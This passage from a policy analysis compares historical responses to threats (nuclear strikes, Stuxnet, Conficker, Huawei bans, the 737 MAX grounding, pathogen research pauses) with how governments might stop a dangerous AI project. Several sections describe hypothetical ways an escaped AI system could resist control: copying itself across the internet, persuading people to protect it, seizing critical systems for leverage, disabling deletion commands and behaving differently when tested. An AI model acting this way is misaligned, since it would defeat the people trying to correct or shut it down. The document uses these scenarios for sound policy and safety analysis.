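| India and Pakistan | 1982–1987 | Indira Gandhi approved a strike and cancelled it at the last minute |
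| United States and North Korea | 1994 | Washington was prepared to risk war, but the two governments reached a temporary agreement |

Fear of the consequences did influence some of these decisions. Indian officials worried about condemnation, and American officials thought the military consequences of attacking China or North Korea would be too severe. This is compatible with the statistical result if such fears deter leaders who feel moderately threatened but not those who believe their country's survival is at stake.

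The nuclear record is more useful for predicting how states would respond to a rival's success than how they would respond to an AI system escaping control. Israel did not attack Algeria's nuclear programme, partly because the two countries had never fought a major war. An escaped system would be as dangerous from an ally's laboratory as from a rival's, but the ally would probably accept a warning and help.

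Attacks on nuclear-armed states are rarer still. The Soviet Union considered striking China's nuclear facilities in 1969 but did not. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991 but missed. A strike by China or the United States on the other's data centres would therefore have almost no precedent, although a secret cyberattack would have more.

### What the attacks achieved

Whether an attack prevents a bomb depends on what remains afterwards and how the target responds:

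| Target | Attack | Immediate effect | Aftermath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak reactor, Iraq | Israeli air raid, 1981 | Destroyed the reactor | Iraq pursued a larger, secret programme |
| Al Kibar reactor, Syria | Israeli air raid, 2007 | Heavily damaged the reactor | Syria levelled the site and is not known to have rebuilt it |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | Stuxnet computer worm, about 2009–2010 | Probably broke about 1,000 centrifuges | Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium |
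| Enrichment plants and other sites, Iran | Israeli and US strikes, June 2025 | Destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants | Iran could build a bomb less quickly, but inspectors lost access |

France had supplied the Osirak reactor for civilian use, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, inspected it. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that Iraq had no firm weapons programme before the raid, and that the raid persuaded its leaders to start one in secret. They greatly increased funding and staff. The raid did remove one possible source of bomb material, so it may have gained some time while making Iraq's leaders more determined to build a bomb.

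Syria's reactor was a better target. It was not yet operating, and Syria depended on North Korean help to build it. Syria also had no large programme to fall back on. President George W. Bush refused Israel's request that the United States bomb the reactor because he expected "severe blowback". Israel then bombed it, and Fuhrmann notes that few leaders condemned the raid.

Stuxnet is the closest precedent for the secret sabotage proposed under MAIM. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel. It changed the speed of the uranium-enriching centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant while showing their operators normal readings. It killed nobody and did not start a war, but it spread to computers far from the plant. After an attack on an AI training run, the developer could likewise discover the fault, return to an earlier saved version and improve its security.

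### Iran since June 2025

The latest attacks have done far more damage than Stuxnet, but Iran may still have the material it needs for a nuclear bomb. According to Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*, US intelligence had estimated that Iran would need three to six months to build one. After the strikes of June 2025, the estimate rose to between nine months and a year.

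This is an estimate of how long Iran, which denies wanting a bomb, would take to build one once it decided to. The extra six months or so would give other governments more time to detect the attempt and respond, but would not necessarily delay a bomb if Iran had not decided to build one.

The war that began on 28 February 2026 had not changed the estimate by May. American forces had mostly struck conventional military targets, although Israel also struck nuclear facilities. Ynet notes that the true setback could be greater because Israel killed leading nuclear scientists and the strikes weakened Iran's air defences. In August, experts still considered the main sites badly damaged, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026).

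The biggest uncertainty is what happened to Iran's enriched uranium. Before June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in July 2026 that it was probably still at the damaged sites, but that inspectors had to return to be certain (Iran International, *IAEA chief says Iran's enriched uranium likely still at nuclear sites*, 2026). *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (Liechtenstein, 2026) quotes the agency as having no information on the stockpile's "current size, composition or whereabouts".

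After the June 2025 strikes, Iran barred inspectors from the damaged sites. In September it agreed to resume inspections but declared the agreement void when Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions, according to Israel National News' *IAEA chief*. The IAEA's chief, Rafael Grossi, said in June 2026 that inspections were "going to happen", as reported in Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026). When the IAEA reported in November, however, inspectors had gained access only to the Bushehr power plant, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

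The IAEA does not know where Iran's newest enrichment plant is. Inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June 2025, but the bombing began that day, according to Mediafax's *Mister în jurul unei instalații nucleare din Iran*. The attacks reduced Iran's ability to make a bomb quickly, but they also made it harder for other states to notice if it tries. A strike on an AI project could likewise end the inspections that MAIM depends on.

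The war that began in February 2026 has also killed far more people than the Osirak raid, which killed eleven. The New Arab's *UN unable to inspect Iran nuclear sites after US-Israeli attacks* reports at least 8,000 deaths. Force has not made Iran more willing to compromise, and in July US intelligence analysts judged that continuing strikes were unlikely to soften its negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026).

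### Iraq in 2003: a war over a false alarm

In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq to remove weapons of mass destruction, but Iraq no longer had any stockpiles. Inspectors had returned before the invasion, and on 7 March the IAEA told the UN Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later. The New Arab notes that official reports in 2004 found that both countries' intelligence services had relied on unreliable information.

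Iraq had hidden a large nuclear programme before 1991, so many analysts took the lack of evidence in 2003 as a sign that it was hiding one again. People could make the same mistake with an AI system that has deceived its developer once, by treating every later test it passes as proof of better deception. The suspicion could be right, but if no test result could weaken it, further tests can't help anyone decide whether to attack.

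The governments could also have waited, because the inspectors were still working and Iraq was not about to use a nuclear weapon. Leaders considering an attack on an AI project might have less time if they thought it was close to success. That makes it more important to decide in advance what evidence would justify an attack, and who outside the intelligence services should check that evidence.

### Inspections and supplier controls

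Most countries have promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, and they let the IAEA check their nuclear materials. Countries that export nuclear equipment also restrict sensitive sales. These measures often fail to detect or stop a determined government, but they can delay it without killing anyone or ending inspectors' access.

Iraq concealed much of its nuclear programme from IAEA inspectors in the 1980s. During the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft missed some facilities because the United States didn't know that they existed or where they were. After the war, inspectors with much wider powers found and dismantled most of the programme. Heavy sanctions put pressure on Iraq to cooperate, and in 1993 the United States fired missiles at an Iraqi plant to punish the government for obstructing the inspectors.

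The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran can be roughly compared with bombing. It limited uranium enrichment to 3.67%, capped the stockpile and gave inspectors regular access. US officials estimated that it increased the time Iran would need to produce material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. The estimates for the 2025 strikes refer to building a whole bomb, so the figures are not directly comparable. But the agreement also delayed Iran by months, and inspectors could watch for violations. However, some of its limits were temporary, and it began to collapse after the United States withdrew in 2018.

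Controls on suppliers have slowed nuclear programmes, but smugglers have found ways around them. A network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Chip controls could gain time for an AI agreement in the same way, but inspectors would still need access to data centres to learn what a buyer is training.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

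An AI model is harder to destroy than a uranium stockpile because its owner can easily copy it. Destroying 90% of Iran's stockpile would leave 44 kilograms, enough for about one bomb, but after losing 90% of a model's copies, its owner would still have the complete model and could make more copies in hours. An attack on data centres could still limit how many copies run, but sabotage works best before training is finished. This gives an attacker a reason to act early, when the evidence of danger is weakest.

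The ease of copying models could also make an attack less necessary. If China stole the weights of an American model, or the United States stole those of a Chinese one, the theft might erase the leader's advantage. But it would not reduce the danger of losing control, because two governments could then lose control of the model instead of one.

Governments controlled the nuclear programmes in these cases, but private companies own many of the leading AI projects. A government can't reliably promise to stop work it doesn't know about, and a rival can't assume that an alarming project is official policy. A missile strike on a data centre to stop one company's training run might also interrupt services for hospitals and banks that use the same site, possibly in countries that have no part in the dispute.

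Unlike a centrifuge, an AI system might react to an attack. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a superintelligent system could spread copies of itself through the internet, persuade people to protect it, or break into critical systems to gain bargaining leverage. They also cite a suggestion that it could offer its code to foreign governments in return for help. It might also strike first if it expected an attack, like Fearon's gunslingers.

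Sabotage intended to prevent loss of control could therefore cause it. An attack might disable the developer's monitoring computers but leave the AI system running, or the developer might give the system more freedom so that it could help defend the network. A government that discovered a dangerous system abroad might do better to warn the developer, who can shut it down from inside. But the government would have to reveal how it knew about the system, and the developer would have to believe a warning from a rival state.

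## Historical record: malware, a banned supplier, grounded aircraft and paused research

Governments have bombed some nuclear sites, but they rarely respond to a perceived danger this way. More often, a company, a regulator or a group of scientists blocks, bans or pauses whatever seems dangerous. Four cases are well documented: the Conficker computer worm, Huawei's mobile network equipment, the Boeing 737 MAX, and experiments that make viruses more dangerous. In each case, people had to act before they fully understood the danger.

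### The Conficker worm

On 23 October 2008 Microsoft released an urgent fix for a flaw in Windows that let attackers run programs on other people's computers. Four weeks later, somebody released Conficker, a worm that used the flaw to copy itself from computer to computer. Many owners had not installed the fix, and the worm soon infected millions of machines. These formed a botnet, a network that takes instructions from a remote operator. Nobody knew what the operator wanted, and the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, records fears that the operator could use the botnet to attack critical parts of the internet.

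Each day, the infected computers all generated the same new list of 250 web addresses and tried to contact them for instructions. The operator could generate the list too and had to register only one address to reach the botnet, so defenders had to block all 250. If defenders registered an address themselves, they could also record which computers tried to contact it, a technique called sinkholing.

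Support Intelligence, a small security firm, was among the first to act. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) reports that the firm was registering 500 addresses a day at its own expense when it asked for help in January 2009 from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's address system. On 3 February, about ten weeks after the worm's release, ICANN met in Atlanta with Microsoft, the FBI and several registries, the organisations that manage all the addresses with a particular ending, such as .com. The participants volunteered to block the worm's addresses, and the group, which had no official sponsor, became known as the Conficker Working Group.

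Microsoft announced the partnership on 12 February. Eight days later, it received reports of a new version of the worm that would generate 50,000 addresses a day from 1 April, across about 110 domain endings. The group had less than three weeks to enlist registries in more than 100 countries. Some registries refused to block anything without a court order, and even one day's delay could make an order useless because the list changed daily. Even if the registries had blocked 99.9% of the addresses, the operator could still have used 50 a day. The new version also let infected computers pass files directly to one another.

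The working group still cut the operator off from most of the botnet, although nearly a million computers received the new version of the worm. The attack that experts feared never came. In April 2009 some infected machines installed a fake antivirus program, which close to a million people paid for, and police later arrested several people connected with the fraud. The group may have prevented something worse, but nobody has established what the worm's author originally intended.

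Nobody published the total cost of the response. Volunteers gave months of their time, and companies and registries paid for the addresses or waived the fees. People outside the group hardly noticed the blocking, because the addresses were mostly random strings of letters that nobody else wanted.

Cleaning the infected computers went much worse. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used the sinkhole records to track the infection in 62 countries and found nearly a million machines still infected after six years. In the median country, the number fell by 37% a year. At that rate, removing 99% of the infections takes almost ten years. In many countries, Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it infected, so people may have removed much of it by buying new computers.

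Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national centres to help internet providers warn their customers and clean their machines. Asghari and colleagues found that these centres had no visible effect on the speed of the Conficker clean-up. Some providers may have ignored the warnings because the botnet no longer seemed dangerous, but computers that still had Conficker were open to other attacks. About 15% of the internet addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a newer and more serious threat, also appeared in the Conficker records.

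Of these cases, Conficker worked most like an escaped AI system would. It copied itself, switched off security software and spread faster than anyone could remove it. Responders contained it without neutralising it, which was good enough because an infected computer did very little without instructions. A copy of an AI model would not need instructions, so each surviving copy could keep working after responders had cut it off. But it would need powerful servers rather than a home computer, so responders would have fewer machines to search.

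The other big difference is how fast the threat can adapt. Conficker changed only when its author wrote a new version, and defenders had weeks to prepare for the April version. A capable AI system might change its methods within minutes of detecting that they had stopped working.

### Deleting malware from private computers

American officials no longer have to wait for owners to remove malware from their computers. In August 2024 the Justice Department obtained the first of nine warrants to delete PlugX, a spying program used by Chinese state-backed hackers, from private computers in the United States. French police and the security company Sekoia.io had found they could send infected machines a command to delete the program. The FBI tested the command to make sure it would not damage anything else. By January 2025 the FBI had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks, according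 to the department's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*.

Most owners didn't know their computers were infected, and the FBI notified them through their internet providers. The Record notes that the government delayed public disclosure until January. This secrecy kept the hackers from reacting, but it also meant owners could not object before the FBI changed their machines.

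Officials have since used the same approach on other equipment. In April 2026 the FBI reset home and office routers in more than 23 states that Russian military intelligence had hijacked. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network* says that owners can reverse the changes, for example by pressing the reset button. In November the department announced that it had removed the Gootloader malware from more than 100 servers. Criminals had been using it since 2018, according to the US Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026).

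These operations show that a judge can let officials delete a program from thousands of private machines without asking each owner, which could be useful against stolen copies of an AI model. But they came late, since the hackers had been using PlugX since at least 2014. The warrants covered only computers in the United States, and the method depended on the program responding to a command. An AI system trying to avoid deletion would probably disable such a command.

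Networks without a central server can be broken up, but it is harder. In Sality, a botnet that first appeared in 2003, infected computers contacted one another directly, and every 40 minutes each checked whether the others on its list were still online. Investigators used these checks to replace the entries on the lists with their own machines, which cut off the operator (Help Net Security, *Global sinkhole operation ends Sality botnet’s 23-year run*, 2026). Europol had been supporting efforts against Sality since 2017 (The Brussels Times, *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices*, 2026). The method worked because Sality's communications followed a fixed pattern that researchers had time to study.

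### Huawei and 5G networks

Governments acted against Huawei because of what it might do later. They feared that China could order the company to spy through 5G mobile networks or disable them, and a 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to assist the intelligence services. Huawei denies that its equipment is a security risk. In August 2018 Australia became the first country to exclude the company from 5G.

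In January 2020 Britain barred Huawei from the core of its 5G networks, the part that controls the rest, and limited it to 35% of the access network, which connects phones to masts. British security experts thought they could manage the remaining risk. But in July the government decided to ban purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of the year and to have all Huawei equipment removed from 5G networks by the end of 2027.

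Huawei's known conduct had not changed in those six months. The UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* explains that new American sanctions had cut the company off from the chip technology it relied on. British experts said they could not guarantee the security of equipment made with substitutes. The United States had therefore changed Britain's assessment of the equipment without proving that Huawei had done anything wrong.

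Sweden excluded Huawei before auctioning its 5G frequencies, and a court upheld the decision. Romania and Estonia passed laws in 2021 that excluded Chinese suppliers in practice, while France let permits for Huawei equipment expire, according to CursDeGuvernare's *17 CEO ai unor companii de telecomunicații europene avertizează Comisia*. Germany gave operators until the end of 2026 to remove Chinese components from the core of their networks, and until the end of 2029 to replace critical management functions elsewhere.

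The governments were judging the same supplier, so differences in the evidence probably explain little of why their responses differed. A likelier reason is how much Huawei equipment each country already had. Germany requires operators to remove less than Britain does, and it is one of the countries with the most equipment to replace. Trade with China and pressure from Washington also mattered, and these influences can't be cleanly separated in these cases.

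The European Commission's 2020 guidance was voluntary, and governments applied it unevenly. To make the rules more uniform, the Commission proposed compulsory measures against high-risk suppliers on 20 January 2026, which would give mobile operators 36 months to remove those suppliers' equipment, according to Euronews (2026). In May several member states asked whether the EU had the legal power to do this, according to Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States' Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026). By 22 September governments had deleted the 36-month deadline from the draft, according to Reuters' *European telcos may get more time to phase out high-risk suppliers*. They preferred a period that depends on the level of risk, the age of the equipment and the alternatives available.

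The governments' retreat followed complaints about the expense. Seven operators commissioned a study that put the direct cost of replacing the equipment across the EU at about €35 billion, according to Telecompaper's *EU operators estimate cost of replacing risky network vendors*. *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear will cost 3 times official* (Huang, 2026) gives an upper figure of $46 billion, roughly three times what the Commission had suggested. Operators that want a longer deadline have a motive to overestimate the cost, and the Commission has a motive to underestimate it.

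Britain's experience suggests that removing Huawei was difficult even after the government had firmly decided to do it. The minister responsible expected the ban to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by up to two years, according to ITPro's *UK gov bans Huawei from 5G network in major U-turn*, while GSMA Intelligence's *Huawei's ban in the UK* puts the delay at up to three years. The government did not issue binding orders to 35 operators until October 2022. It also moved the deadline for removing Huawei from the network core from January to December 2023 because a few operators might otherwise have had outages, according to the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022).

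BT, one of the largest operators, missed even the later date. By then it had removed 99% of the equipment from its core, and the rest managed customers' data allowances rather than carrying traffic (Data Center Dynamics' *BT edges closer to Huawei removal from core network*). BT had warned that the work could cost more than £500 million, according to ITPro's *BT misses key Huawei kit removal deadline*.

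The bans are gradually removing Huawei equipment from phone networks, but their effect on spying is harder to judge, because a determined government can look for other ways in. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into several of the largest American phone companies, which did not rely on Huawei equipment.

For AI, the main lesson of the Huawei case is about dependence. If hospitals and banks relied on a model that officials distrusted but could not prove dangerous, officials would probably prefer a gradual phase-out to an abrupt ban. Britain's phase-out of Huawei takes seven and a half years, which is reasonable only if the danger is not urgent. The abandoned 35% limit may be the more useful precedent, because a limit on how much any one model controls is easy to introduce while few services depend on that model.

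### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators acted much faster in March 2019, when they feared another airliner would crash. A Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air had crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. On 10 March an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed soon after take-off, killing 157. In both cases a faulty sensor led an automatic system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals before the Lion Air crash.

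China grounded its MAX aircraft on 11 March, the day after the second crash. Chinese airlines had almost 100 of the roughly 390 in service, so the decision was expensive for them. Indonesia acted the same day, and the European Union followed on 12 March. That day, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, still saw no basis for grounding it. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, citing evidence from the crash site and satellite data that linked the two flights.

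China grounded the aircraft after two similar accidents to a new model within five months, without waiting for proof that the crashes had the same cause. The FAA wanted data first, and it also had its own approval of the aircraft to defend. China's regulator had no such stake, though China's relations with the United States were poor at the time, which may have made the decision easier.

The delay looks much longer if counted from the Lion Air crash. The FAA had responded to that accident by reminding pilots of an emergency procedure while Boeing worked on new software. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the fault, but the aircraft kept flying. OpenAI's handling of its agents followed a similar pattern in 2026, when a second, much smaller incident led to a broader pause than the attack on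 Hugging Face had.

Before regulators let the MAX return, Boeing had to make MCAS compare two sensors instead of relying on one, limit how often it could act, and ensure that pilots could always overpower it. Pilots needed new simulator training, and airlines had to test each aircraft before it carried passengers again. The FAA lifted its grounding order on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. European regulators followed in January 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023.

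The grounding cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, and it worked. No airline could secretly keep flying a MAX, and no MAX has crashed because of MCAS since. But Boeing still had other safety problems. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX 9 in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts, and the FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day.

A regulator could withdraw a widely used AI product in much the same way, as the Commerce Department did within hours in June 2026. But aviation regulators had advantages that AI regulators mostly lack. They knew where every aircraft was, had clear authority to ground it, and could test the repair against a known fault. An aircraft also behaves the same whether or not an inspector is on board. A model that recognises tests may behave differently during them, so passing is weaker evidence that it is safe to return to service.

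### Cruise's driverless cars

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits because it doubted the company's honesty as well as the safety of its cars. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the permits on 24 October. It said Cruise had misrepresented safety information and had not shown it the footage of the dragging.

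Cruise replied that it had shown officials the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise found that employees had tried to play it, but that a poor internet connection interfered and nobody told the officials about the dragging. Cruise stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide two days after the suspension, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024. Waymo, a competitor, kept its permits.

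Driverless travel continued in California after the accident, and Cruise might have had a shorter suspension if it had given a candid account of what happened. When a regulator depends on a company to explain what its system did, the company's omission of a fact can matter more than the system's fault. OpenAI faces a similar problem with Attorney General Bonta, who has complained about how little it told him.

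### Pauses in risky pathogen research

In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 has killed about half the people with confirmed infections but does not spread easily between people. Critics feared that an altered virus might escape from a laboratory, or that someone might use the published methods to make one. Supporters argued that the experiments could help health authorities recognise dangerous strains in nature.

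The scientists acted first. On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which eventually lasted a year. They ended it in January 2013, saying that they had explained the benefits of the work and that governments had had time to review their policies. Researchers with American funding still had to wait for new US guidelines. The two teams had published their methods in 2012, so a later pause could not keep them secret.

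A series of accidents led to the next pause. In the summer of 2014 American officials disclosed that government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. None of these accidents involved an altered virus of the kind critics feared. In October the White House stopped new funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous in mammals, and asked researchers already doing such work to pause voluntarily.

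The funding pause halted 21 projects at first, though the National Institutes of Health later allowed about ten to continue. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for proposals that might create a potential pandemic pathogen. This review allowed the work to resume without new evidence that the experiments were safe. The 737 MAX returned to service after engineers had corrected a known fault, but no comparable repair existed for the general risk of a laboratory accident.

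Both pauses did little harm compared with the MAX grounding. They mainly delayed research and disrupted careers. Researchers seem to have respected the voluntary pause, but neither pause covered every risk. The funding pause did not apply to privately funded work or to laboratories abroad without American funding, and existing samples stayed in freezers.

In May 2024 the Biden administration published stricter rules for the research, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered a new policy within 120 days. His order also stopped federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind in countries such as China, and paused other federally funded work until the policy was ready. The September deadline passed without a new policy. A pause with no agreed end can therefore last for reasons that have little to do with the danger.

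The pause in flu experiments is the nearest precedent for a preventive pause in AI development. In both fields, researchers say they need to create dangerous abilities to understand them, and results can be impossible to withdraw once published. But the flu researchers were a small group who mostly knew one another and depended on public grants. AI developers have far more money at stake, and governments do not control most of it. A few dozen flu researchers stopped the experiments for a year by signing a letter, but a similar letter from AI researchers would not bind the companies that employ them.

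### Speed, cost and completeness

| Case | Time to act | Cost | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | About ten weeks from release to the Atlanta meeting | Volunteers' time and registration fees; no published total | Nearly a million infected computers after six years |
| PlugX | About ten years from first use to the first US warrant | No published total | Infected computers outside the operation |
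| Huawei in Britain | Six months from a limit to a ban, then over seven years for removal | Up to £2 billion, by the government's estimate | Some equipment until the end of 2027 |
| 737 MAX | One to three days after the second crash, more than four months after the first | About $20 billion for Boeing | No passenger flights until regulators approved repairs |
| Cruise in California | 22 days | Loss of the driverless business | Competitors' cars |
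| Pathogen research | Months in 2012 and 2014 | Delayed research | Published methods, existing samples and work outside the pauses |

The MAX grounding was one of the most expensive responses but also the fastest, because 346 people had died, regulators already had the necessary power, and airlines could use other aircraft. Removing Huawei equipment has taken years because phone networks cannot run without a replacement. Similarly, an AI product that customers could easily replace would be faster to withdraw than one built into essential services.

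How complete each response was depended mainly on whether the authorities could find what they wanted to stop. Every 737 MAX had a registration number, but the Conficker worm was on computers whose owners did not know they had it. A government that withdrew an AI model from sale could confirm with the developer within a day that sales had stopped, but it might still be searching for stolen copies years later.

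### A threat that drew little response

These cases are well known partly because someone responded, so they are not a random sample of perceived threats. If institutions had acted on only 5 of 50 serious warnings, a history of those five would make it look as if institutions usually act. The Lion Air crash would probably seem an ordinary accident today if the Ethiopian Airlines crash had not followed it.

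One threat that drew little response is a weakness in Signalling System 7, which phone companies use to route calls and text messages between networks. Engineers designed the system in the 1970s, when only a few trusted companies had access. In 2014 German researchers showed that anyone with access could locate phones and intercept calls and messages. In 2017 an operator in Germany confirmed that thieves had used the system to intercept bank security codes and empty customers' accounts.

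Phone companies have added filters, but many still use the system, and governments have ordered nothing on the scale of the Huawei removals, although these attacks, unlike those feared from Huawei, had already happened. Governments had no foreign supplier to exclude and no single crash to investigate, and hundreds of companies would have had to replace equipment that worked well enough for their customers. An AI system that slowly gained access through many small weaknesses in different companies could meet a similarly weak response.
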